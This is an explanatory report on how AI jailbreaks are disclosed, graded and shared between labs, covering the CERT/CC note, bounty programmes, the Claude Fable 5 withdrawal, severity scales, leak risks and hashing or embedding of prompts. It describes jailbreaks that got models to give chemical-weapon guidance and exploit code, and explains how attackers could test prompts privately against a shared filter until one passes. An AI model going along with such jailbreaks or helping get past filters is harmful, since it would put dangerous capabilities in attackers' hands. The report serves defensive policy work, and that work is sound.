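CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. It had notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, giving them 50 days' warning. It gave Meta 38 days, from 18 March, and X, which the note lists as the vendor of Grok, 17 days, from 8 April. The unequal warning is a weakness in a process meant to give everyone time to prepare, and the note does not explain it.

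According to the note, various companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though it also names DeepSeek among the affected products. It lists the other six companies as "Unknown". CERT/CC could deliver the report to every company but could not make them reply. Because it could publish without their replies, a company could not keep the flaw quiet by ignoring the report.

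### Missing channels and broad non-disclosure agreements

A researcher who wants to deal with the companies directly has few options. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channels that existed on 3 August 2026. Both authors have direct experience and some stake in the matter. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

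| Company | Where to report a jailbreak, August 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The company must admit the researcher; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same weapons | Admission and a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even repaired flaws |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement |
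| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No way to track what happens to a report |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | None |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

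Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google is right that no single repair will make a model immune, but a company can block a particular jailbreak while it works on the underlying weakness, provided it knows about the jailbreak. Google's argument may be a reason not to pay a bounty for each jailbreak, but it is not a reason to make researchers report one with a thumbs-down button. The button lets a user mark a response as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it.

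A different problem with the two paid programmes is that each lets one company control information that its rivals need. OpenAI's terms put all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's forbid participants to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without express consent, even after the company has fixed it. It isn't clear whether a researcher who has signed may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Someone who took a jailbreak like the one in VU#667211 to a bounty programme might have been unable to warn the makers of the other seven products.

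Some secrecy is necessary, at least until the company has fixed the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let the agreements keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs. They want permission to describe the work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and exceptions for telling governments and other affected labs. The exception for other labs seems the most valuable, since it would protect more users without making anything public.

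Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already works roughly this way. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber than about weapons, because it launched the cyber programme after a public dispute with the US government. There may also be a better reason. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the lab repairs its model, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch. That would justify withholding a model's answers about weapons, but it hardly justifies permanently hiding that somebody obtained them.

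Strict terms can also drive people away. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that those who signed would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. Some researchers simply post their jailbreaks on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels.

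Even researchers with good contacts struggle to get their reports judged fairly. Gleave's organisation can reach staff at most of the labs, but it reports that the labs dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Labs usually grade jailbreaks against unpublished criteria. They also have a reason to rate severity low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack.

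### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's longer-term remedy is a clearinghouse, a third party that receives reports, checks them and passes them to those affected. A report would go through it in four steps:

1. A researcher submits the jailbreak at any time of year, after the clearinghouse has verified who they are.
2. Staff grade it against criteria that all the frontier labs helped to write. Outside specialists check whether the model's answers are as dangerous as they look.
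3. The clearinghouse notifies every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at once. An embargo begins, meaning an agreed period during which nobody makes the flaw public.
4. When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish with credit and receives a bounty paid for by the labs. The clearinghouse also publishes figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

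CERT/CC already does much of the third step, and FLARE-AI could supply the form for the first. The grading, the bounty and the regular statistics would be new. The US government is also creating a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June 2026.

The main objection to a clearinghouse is that it would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues warn that gathering reports in one place could help attackers find unrepaired flaws, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. But a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks has to keep them at least until its staff have reproduced them. It could delete the working prompts once every affected lab has a fix, but then it couldn't test whether a later model has the same flaw.

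The published jailbreak counts would need careful reading, because a model that a thousand people have tried to break will probably have more reported jailbreaks than one that nobody tested, even if the first model is safer. Time to fix is a better measure of how a lab behaves, because it depends less on how many people were looking. If the labs pay for the bounties, the clearinghouse will also depend on money from the companies whose failures it grades. A fixed annual contribution would be safer than a charge for each severe jailbreak, which would give every lab a financial reason to argue for a lower grade.

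### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A public dispute about how severe one jailbreak was led to Anthropic's cyber programme. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first. The account of what happened next comes mostly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources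 on both sides.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat", which it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

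Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results. It had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the model had given the researchers the kind of help that defenders need from AI, and that the government's response was out of proportion. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and have the analysis re-examined. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated case when it should have fixed it or paused access.

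Over the next two weeks Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can check it by running the same tests on models already on the market.

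Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic released the models with new safeguards under an agreement with the Commerce Department.

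A jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new led to the withdrawal of a widely used model. If the government's fears had been right, three days of public access would have been too long. Either way, the two sides had not agreed on how to describe a jailbreak's severity or how to respond at each level of severity.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft of such a scale in early July, after working on it with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

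- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
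- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works at the first attempt scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

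Two further rules can override the sum. If the capability gain is 0, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, graders can raise the level set by the total if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it for a narrow and unreliable jailbreak that reveals a previously unknown, critical flaw in widely used software, or for one that will take a long time to fix. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that yields a textbook attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

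Anthropic's longest example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into Java software around the world. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Beraud (2024) notes that it received 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a way into a vast number of systems before their owners did. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to do the same thing has a capability gain of 0 and is graded CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

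By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would rate at or near CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right, because it would have added little or nothing to what an attacker could already do. Its capability gain would have been high if it had given access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. Applying the scale on 12 June would not have settled which account was correct, but it would have shown that the way to find out was to give other models the same tasks. That test requires the details of the jailbreak, and Anthropic says the officials who called that afternoon gave none.

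Measuring a flaw against existing tools could make its grade too low when many models share it. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools. Suppose one jailbreak unlocks the same dangerous help from eight companies' models. Each company could argue that an attacker gains nothing from its model because the other seven give the same help. The draft doesn't say whether the comparison should include other models after a jailbreak or only as they normally behave. It should probably include only their normal behavior, since otherwise the flaws that affect the most people could get the lowest grades.

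*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, 0DIN, avoids this problem by scoring a jailbreak higher when it affects more models and vendors. That seems right for deciding how many companies need a warning. It's less useful for deciding how alarmed a government should be, because a jailbreak can work on ten models and still produce only what a search engine would.

The discoverability axis could also lead a lab to pay responsible researchers less, if it sets bounties by the final level. A jailbreak scores higher when the researcher posts it online than when they keep it confidential. This accurately reflects the present danger, but it would reduce the bounty for researchers who keep their findings confidential. A programme could avoid this by basing the reward on the other three axes.

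### The CNAS axes and a proposal from the labs

A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed that the US government should do the grading. Its grading scheme also has four axes, called universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

| What the grader judges | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker obtains | Capability gain: improvement on existing tools | Unlocks: from capabilities already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
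| How many kinds of request it works for | Breadth: across cyberattack tasks | Universality: from one prompt to many prompts in several fields |
| How long it lasts within a task | No separate axis | Depth: from one exchange to long tasks that the model carries out by itself |
| Who could use it | Discoverability and ease of weaponization | Diffusion: from one skilled team to anyone who can read a published prompt |

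Depth is the main addition in the CNAS axes. A jailbreak that lasts for one answer may give an attacker advice, but one that lasts through a long task could get the model to carry out the attack itself. Anthropic's scale might reflect this indirectly through capability gain or ease of weaponization, but a grader could easily overlook it. The CNAS axes also apply to biology and chemistry, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks. However, CNAS gives no scores or levels, so two officials who agreed on every axis could still disagree on the overall result.

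CNAS wants the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, to run a standing process for handling reports of new jailbreaks. The two agencies would receive the reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and grade it. They would then share the result within the government and decide what to make public. The government's response would depend on the grade, and could be a patch, limiting access to users who have proved their identity, or cutting off public access altogether. In June, the government took the last of these measures within a day of Amazon's call.

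The Frontier Model Forum has more recently proposed a CVSS-style scale that would rate jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its scale has a better chance of being adopted across the industry than one company's draft. But the labs would still be writing the standard for grading their own failures, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave had asked for one that no individual vendor controls.

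### Who settles a disputed grade

Two people can score the same jailbreak differently on any of these scales. The floor in Anthropic's draft stops a lab from reducing the level after adding up the scores, but a lab that wants a low grade can still choose low scores to begin with. A capability gain of 0 is especially tempting, because it ends the grading immediately.

In software security, many organisations can add flaws to the CVE catalogue, and Longpre and colleagues note that MITRE acts as a "root" authority that handles disagreements. Flaws in AI models are harder to judge because a jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others, and a company can change its model without users noticing. The arbitrator may therefore be unable to reproduce what the researcher saw.

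A closer precedent is the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, where hundreds of people tested an AI model. The organisers told participants in writing what the model was for and what counted as a flaw. Participants had to support each reported failure with statistical evidence rather than a single bad answer, and an independent panel ruled on disputes. This worked for one event with known rules. A permanent panel for frontier models would also need people qualified to judge whether an answer about a pathogen, for example, is correct and dangerous. Labs would have to let them test a model with its safeguards in place.

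Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a lighter version for labs that still grade their own jailbreaks. A researcher could appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the lab's published criteria. The lab could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in its public statistics. This version would need little setup and would show which labs often overrule the experts. It would help little in an emergency like the one in June, when the parties had only hours and the disagreement was between a lab and a government.

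For those cases, CAISI may be the best candidate in the United States, because it already tests models and could reproduce a jailbreak without making it public. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the June dispute and, Anthropic reports, agreed that both were extremely strong. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which, according to CNAS, issued the export controls. A lab in a dispute with the government would have reason to doubt CAISI's independence as an arbiter, and a foreign lab would have more reason to doubt it.

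Ordinary disputes may not need a final ruling. In VU#667211, CERT/CC called the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own but more dangerous because they affected so many systems, and it printed DeepSeek's different view in the same note so readers could compare them. A clearinghouse could likewise publish its own score on each axis beside the lab's, leaving out the working prompt. If a lab scored capability gain at 0 and the clearinghouse scored it at 3, the lab would then have to explain the difference to its customers.

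## Who may see the data and how leaks are prevented

A clearinghouse can publish its grades without the working prompts, but labs need those prompts to repair their models. Anyone who receives a prompt can leak it, whether deliberately, by accident or through a break-in. The pool's operators therefore have to decide how many people may read each kind of record and how much of it they need to see.

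### The chance of a leak

Suppose m organisations receive a record and each leaks it with probability q in a given year, independently of the others. One organisation keeps the secret with probability 1 − q and all of them keep it with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 members and 55% with 80. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange findings through a confidential channel, is closer to 10 members than to 80.

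Sharing a report with more labs also protects more of them. In the earlier example, a report was worth 3 to each lab that read it. If a leak would do damage of 1,000 on the same scale, an eleventh reader who raises the chance of a leak by 0.9 percentage points adds 9 to the expected damage, which is more than the 3 that reader gains. If a leak would do damage of only 100, the eleventh reader adds 0.9 and is worth including. A single membership list for every kind of record would therefore include too many labs for working jailbreaks or too few for incident summaries.

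The formula assumes that leaks are independent and that every member is equally careful, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Members may use the same software supplier or answer to the same government, so one cause can make several of them leak together. For a given q, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one leak but makes a leak larger when it happens. Differences between members matter more. If 10 of the 80 members each have a 10% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak rises from 55% to 83%, and removing those 10 lowers it to 51%. Members may also take less care in a large pool, where the managers would struggle to trace a leak.

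The timing of a leak also matters, because a leaked flaw does much less harm once a fix is in place. Suppose a pool sends out details of new flaws every month, a fixed time before the fixes come out, and members leak at a steady rate of 1% a year. The table gives the chance that at least one leak in a year happens before the fix.

| Time between warning and fix | 10 members | 80 members |
|---|---|---|
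| No fix during the year | 10% | 55% |
| 14 days | 4.5% | 31% |
| 5 days | 1.6% | 12% |
| 24 hours | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 6 hours | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The short periods look safer here than they are, since someone who means to leak will do it at once. Releasing a fix doesn't end the danger either. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (November 2026) reports that attackers can now build a working attack within hours of learning of a flaw, while 38% of critical exposures remain unpatched more than five days after Microsoft's monthly updates. A lab that runs its own model can repair it for every user at once, but it can't repair copies whose weights people have downloaded, so a jailbreak of those copies may stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses them.

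### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the monthly patches, so that they can update their own products in time. Microsoft shares the details because the programme protects its customers. In return, it requires its partners to use the details to build their own protections and to report how those protections performed. The programme had 81 participants in 2021, according to TechCentral (2021). By 2025 it had around 100, including at least 19 Chinese companies, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

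The one leak that Microsoft has confirmed dates from 2012. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows on 13 March and learned two days later that code exploiting it was public. The company acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had shared with its partners. Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Wee's statement doesn't name the flaw, but SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* identifies it as the one patched in March.

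Two later leaks are only suspected. Claims Journal (2025) reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in Exchange, its email server, before a worldwide hacking campaign. In the second case, in July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal.

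The main argument for a leak in the SharePoint case is the timing of the attacks. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told its partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to as early as 7 July, one day before the planned patch, and attributes some of them to groups backed by the Chinese state. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* reports that Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro believes details leaked from the programme.

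Beijing has denied involvement. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but said only that it had "multiple working theories". The dates are consistent with a leak, but also with attackers who found the flaws independently or got them elsewhere, since somebody had already discovered them in May.

These cases give a rough check on the 1% used above. The programme has had about 80 partners over 17 years, or some 1,360 partner-years. One confirmed case in that time puts q at about 0.07%, and counting the two suspected ones raises it to about 0.2%. At 0.2%, a pool of 80 has a 15% chance of a leak each year. The true rate is probably higher, because a partner that quietly passed details to one other party might never be noticed.

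Microsoft changed its rules in July 2025, before anyone had publicly established whether there had been a leak. A spokesman said partners in countries where companies must report flaws to the government would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how a flaw works. Instead, they would get a general written description at the same time as the patch. A 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers who find a flaw to report it to a ministry within 48 hours. If the law covers flaws that partners learn about from Microsoft, a partner with two weeks' notice would have to hand over the details long before the patch came out.

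The programme's current rules give these partners general information six hours before the patch, so the 48-hour deadline falls after publication. A partner could still report at once, but the government would learn less and have little time to use it. Other partners get 24 hours, or five days once they have shown that they protect customers and share data on threats. A few join a further tier by invitation. Microsoft did not expel the Chinese companies, and its list of partners still includes Alibaba and Baidu. Customers of those companies probably get protection a little later than before, even if their provider never leaked anything.

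### Tiers, labels, embargoes and anonymity

Vetting and tiers of this kind would suit working jailbreaks. A vetted lab would get the full record and could reproduce the flaw, while everybody else would get a summary or a fix. Defenders who don't qualify, often because they are small or based in the wrong country, would lose out. A pool could easily copy Microsoft's condition that applicants disclose any duty to report flaws to a third party. But vetting an organisation reveals little about which of its employees will open the file. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, lists personnel vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priorities. Vetting also assesses applicants only as they are when they apply, and DPTech, for example, had met Microsoft's conditions.

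The Traffic Light Protocol is a cheaper way to limit readers. It is a set of labels that security teams around the world attach to what they send each other:

- RED: only the people who receive the message may read it.
- AMBER: they may pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the sender adds STRICT.
- GREEN: they may share it within their professional community but not publish it.
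- CLEAR: anyone may read it.

The recipient gets the whole record along with instructions on who else may see it. A lab could mark the harmless summary of a record GREEN and its dangerous appendix RED. The labels prevent accidental leaks, such as an engineer forwarding an email to a supplier. They don't stop someone who wants to leak the record, and they don't override a law that requires the recipient to report what it knows.

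An embargo instead limits when people see the details. Some recipients get them early and everyone else waits, so in the meantime customers can't take precautions and researchers can't build on the finding. An embargo fails if somebody breaks it or if it ends before the fix is ready. A longer embargo is more likely to be broken but less likely to end too soon. Embargoes also work only for information that stops being useful to attackers, such as a jailbreak prompt that has been blocked, and not for a model's instructions for a weapon.

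Removing identities protects the contributor more than the public. As with anonymised aviation reports, readers learn what went wrong but not at which company, so they can't ask the contributor questions or judge how careful its testing was. The larger problem is that so few companies build frontier models that a rival may be able to guess which one wrote a report from a date, a contractor's name or an unusual capability. Removing those details as well makes the report less useful, and the jailbreak still works just as well for an attacker who doesn't know who found it.

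### A shared database of terrorist content

Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) help each other find terrorist material without sharing the material itself. Technology companies founded the forum in 2017, when terrorist groups such as ISIS were exploiting social media. A member that finds a terrorist video or image computes its hash, a string of numbers that identifies the file, and adds the hash to a shared database. Other members compute hashes of the files on their own services and look for matches. Anyone who obtained the database would have only the hashes, and reconstructing a file from its hash is extremely difficult.

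GIFCT's database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and only about 200 texts (GIFCT, 2025). Only member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use it. GIFCT had 33 members at the time, and its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports seven more, including Anthropic. Members contribute because the same material tends to turn up on all their services. For example, after an attacker live-streamed the 2019 shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, any platform could expect people to upload copies of the video. Hashes tied to that attack still make up about 31% of those labeled with a particular incident.

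There are two main types of hash. An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it finds only identical copies. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* explains that similarity hashes are mathematically close for images that look alike, but take more computing and storage. A platform can use them to catch cropped or compressed copies, but it has to choose how close two hashes must be to count as a match. If it chooses too loosely, it will flag innocent files.

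Critics object mainly to what goes into the database, which began with material from groups on the United Nations' sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports a UN special rapporteur's concern that states often put names on such lists for political reasons and without due process. It also expects wrongful removals to affect mostly Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that platforms may permanently destroy evidence, and that small platforms have less capacity to review what the database flags.

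GIFCT replies that a match triggers no automatic action, because each company decides under its own rules what to do with the file. That is a good answer for a company with many reviewers, but a small platform without them may delete whatever matches, so one company's mistake could still remove a file from many services.

GIFCT has also widened its criteria in response, and they now cover attackers' manifestos and kinds of behaviour as well as named groups. GIFCT (2021) describes the plan for this change and a human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy BSR. The wider criteria make the database less dependent on the UN list but require more judgement. By the end of 2024, about three quarters of the behaviour labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, which is harder to define than membership of a listed group. In 2024 researchers from START, a US terrorism research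 consortium, reviewed the database, and GIFCT promised to carry out their recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

The reply is weakest on whether anyone can check the hashes. Members can record whether they agree with a hash, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024. Most of it was agreement, which is encouraging but is little evidence about the other 98%. Outsiders can't check a hash either, because it doesn't reveal what the file contained. GIFCT stores no originals, and privacy law requires members to delete theirs after a time, so eventually perhaps nobody can tell whether a hash belonged on the list. Tech Against Terrorism runs a smaller hash list backed by an archive of 53,990 verified files. The archive makes mistakes easier to correct, but it is also a target for theft.

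An AI pool that shared fingerprints of jailbreaks would have similar problems. A wrong entry could make several labs refuse the same legitimate request, such as a defender's attempt to analyse an attack. Outside auditors would need to see how often that happened, but publishing too much about the entries would help attackers. BSR faced this dilemma in its review of Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child abuse online. It suggested publishing some findings and sharing others with a selected group. A jailbreak pool could publish its error rates and show a sample of the prompts only to such a group.

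### Why reworded prompts defeat hashes

A reposted video has to resemble the original because the person reposting it wants viewers to see the same video, but a jailbreak prompt may still work after an attacker changes every word or translates it into another language. An exact hash stops matching if one letter changes. Hashes designed for text tolerate small edits, but they compare wording, so they miss a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. The 200 or so texts in GIFCT's database come from PDFs, which people tend to pass on whole.

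Hashes also hide a short text less well than a video. Someone who suspects that a particular sentence is in the database can hash it and look for a match, whereas nobody can guess a video frame by frame. An attacker with a copy of the database could learn this way which prompts the labs already know about.

Hashes could still help stop people who copy a jailbreak from a website and paste it in unchanged. The jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note needed little rewording to work on different products, so once one lab had seen a prompt, sharing its hash might have stopped the least skilled users everywhere. This would have been a stopgap until the labs fixed their models.

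Embeddings handle rewording better. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes to summarise a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a lab could detect paraphrases by comparing a new prompt's embedding with those in the pool. But embeddings tend to reflect a text's subject, so two jailbreaks that use the same method to ask about different subjects may look unrelated. A safety researcher's question about a jailbreak may also look much like the jailbreak itself.

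Embeddings can also reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained a system to turn embeddings back into text. The system guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). Longer texts are harder to recover, but a jailbreak can be useful even if it isn't recovered word for word. Adding random noise to the embeddings can make recovery harder, but it also makes matching less accurate. Keeping the embedding model secret would help too, but every member needs the model to compare prompts. A pool should therefore guard embeddings of working jailbreaks almost as closely as the prompts themselves.

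### Sharing a filter, or access without copies

A lab could instead use its examples to train a filter and share only the filter. The recipient gets working protection and never handles a dangerous prompt. But the recipient can't see the examples, so it has trouble judging what the filter will miss or adapting it to different rules. It also inherits the filter's mistakes, such as the refusals of harmless programming requests that came with Anthropic's new classifier after Amazon's report.

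A determined attacker may be able to extract some of the examples used to train a shared filter, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The more likely problem is that an attacker with a copy of the filter can test prompts against it in private, as often as they like, until one passes. That prompt may then pass at every lab that relies on the same filter. Running the filter as a service avoids handing out copies and lets the operator notice suspicious testing, but members then have to send the operator their users' prompts.

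The strictest method keeps the records in one place and lets members run analyses on them without taking copies. OpenSAFELY, which researchers built in 2020 to study covid-19 using the records of family doctors in England, works this way. Approved researchers write their analysis on dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. Emergency public-health rules, rather than a reward for sharing, made the records available. An early study covered 17 million adults and identified which groups were most likely to die of covid-19, without the researchers handling any patient's file.

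An AI pool could work the same way by letting a lab submit its model or filter and running every stored jailbreak against it. The lab would get back a score, broken down by type of jailbreak. But a lab that learns its model failed on 12 prompts will find it hard to fix the weakness if it can't read them. The environment might therefore release individual prompts to labs whose models failed on them, so that only labs with something to fix could read each prompt.

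A lab can also learn more than it should from answers that look harmless. If the number of jailbreaks that work on a rival's model rises from 40 to 41 on the day a new member joins, everyone can guess who brought the extra one. The operator can withhold results for small groups, add noise to counts or limit the number of questions. A person who sees a short prompt on the screen can remember it, so the operator has to allow human reading less often than automatic testing.

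If each holder of the records has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 55% when eighty members have copies and 1% when a single host keeps them. But a leak from the host would expose the whole collection, and a larger collection attracts more capable attackers, so the host's chance of a leak is probably higher than 1%. Confidential computing could partly reduce this risk by using special hardware to shield data while a program works on it, even from the people who run the machine. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities, with better sharing of information and incidents second. They were thinking of protecting AI models and their code and data, but the same hardware could protect a pool's jailbreaks.

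### What public datasets release

Researchers have published collections of jailbreaks and red-team findings for years, and each team has had to decide what to leave out. In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 transcripts in which people it had recruited tried to get harmful answers from its models, which were much weaker than today's. Anyone could download the transcripts. JailbreakBench (2024), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, also published working prompts, because other researchers couldn't reproduce results without them. It first shared the prompts with leading AI companies, which amounts to a small coordinated disclosure.

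Other teams restricted access to their data or withheld part of it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had users accept conditions on a form before they could access WildJailbreak (2024), a training set of about 262,000 examples. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP (2024), measures knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, using only questions on neighbouring topics. Its creators removed questions that experts considered too sensitive and restricted access to part of the accompanying biology text. AgentHarm (2024), a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, includes some tasks that are not public.

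| Dataset | What anyone can download | What its creators restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transcripts | Full conversations | Nothing within the released set |
| JailbreakBench | Working prompts | Nothing, but companies saw the prompts first |
| WildJailbreak | A description | The examples, until the user accepts conditions |
| WMDP | Questions on neighbouring topics | Sensitive questions and some biology text |
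| AgentHarm | Part of the tasks | The remaining tasks |

The teams were protecting against different things. AgentHarm keeps some tasks private mainly to prevent cheating, because a developer who trains a model on published tests can raise its score without making it safer. WMDP's omissions are meant to prevent misuse, but they make the benchmark a less direct measure of the danger, since a model could know the related facts and still be unable to help with a weapon. WildJailbreak's form deters casual abuse and records who asked for the data, but a malicious user can lie on it, so it is a much weaker barrier than Microsoft's vetting.

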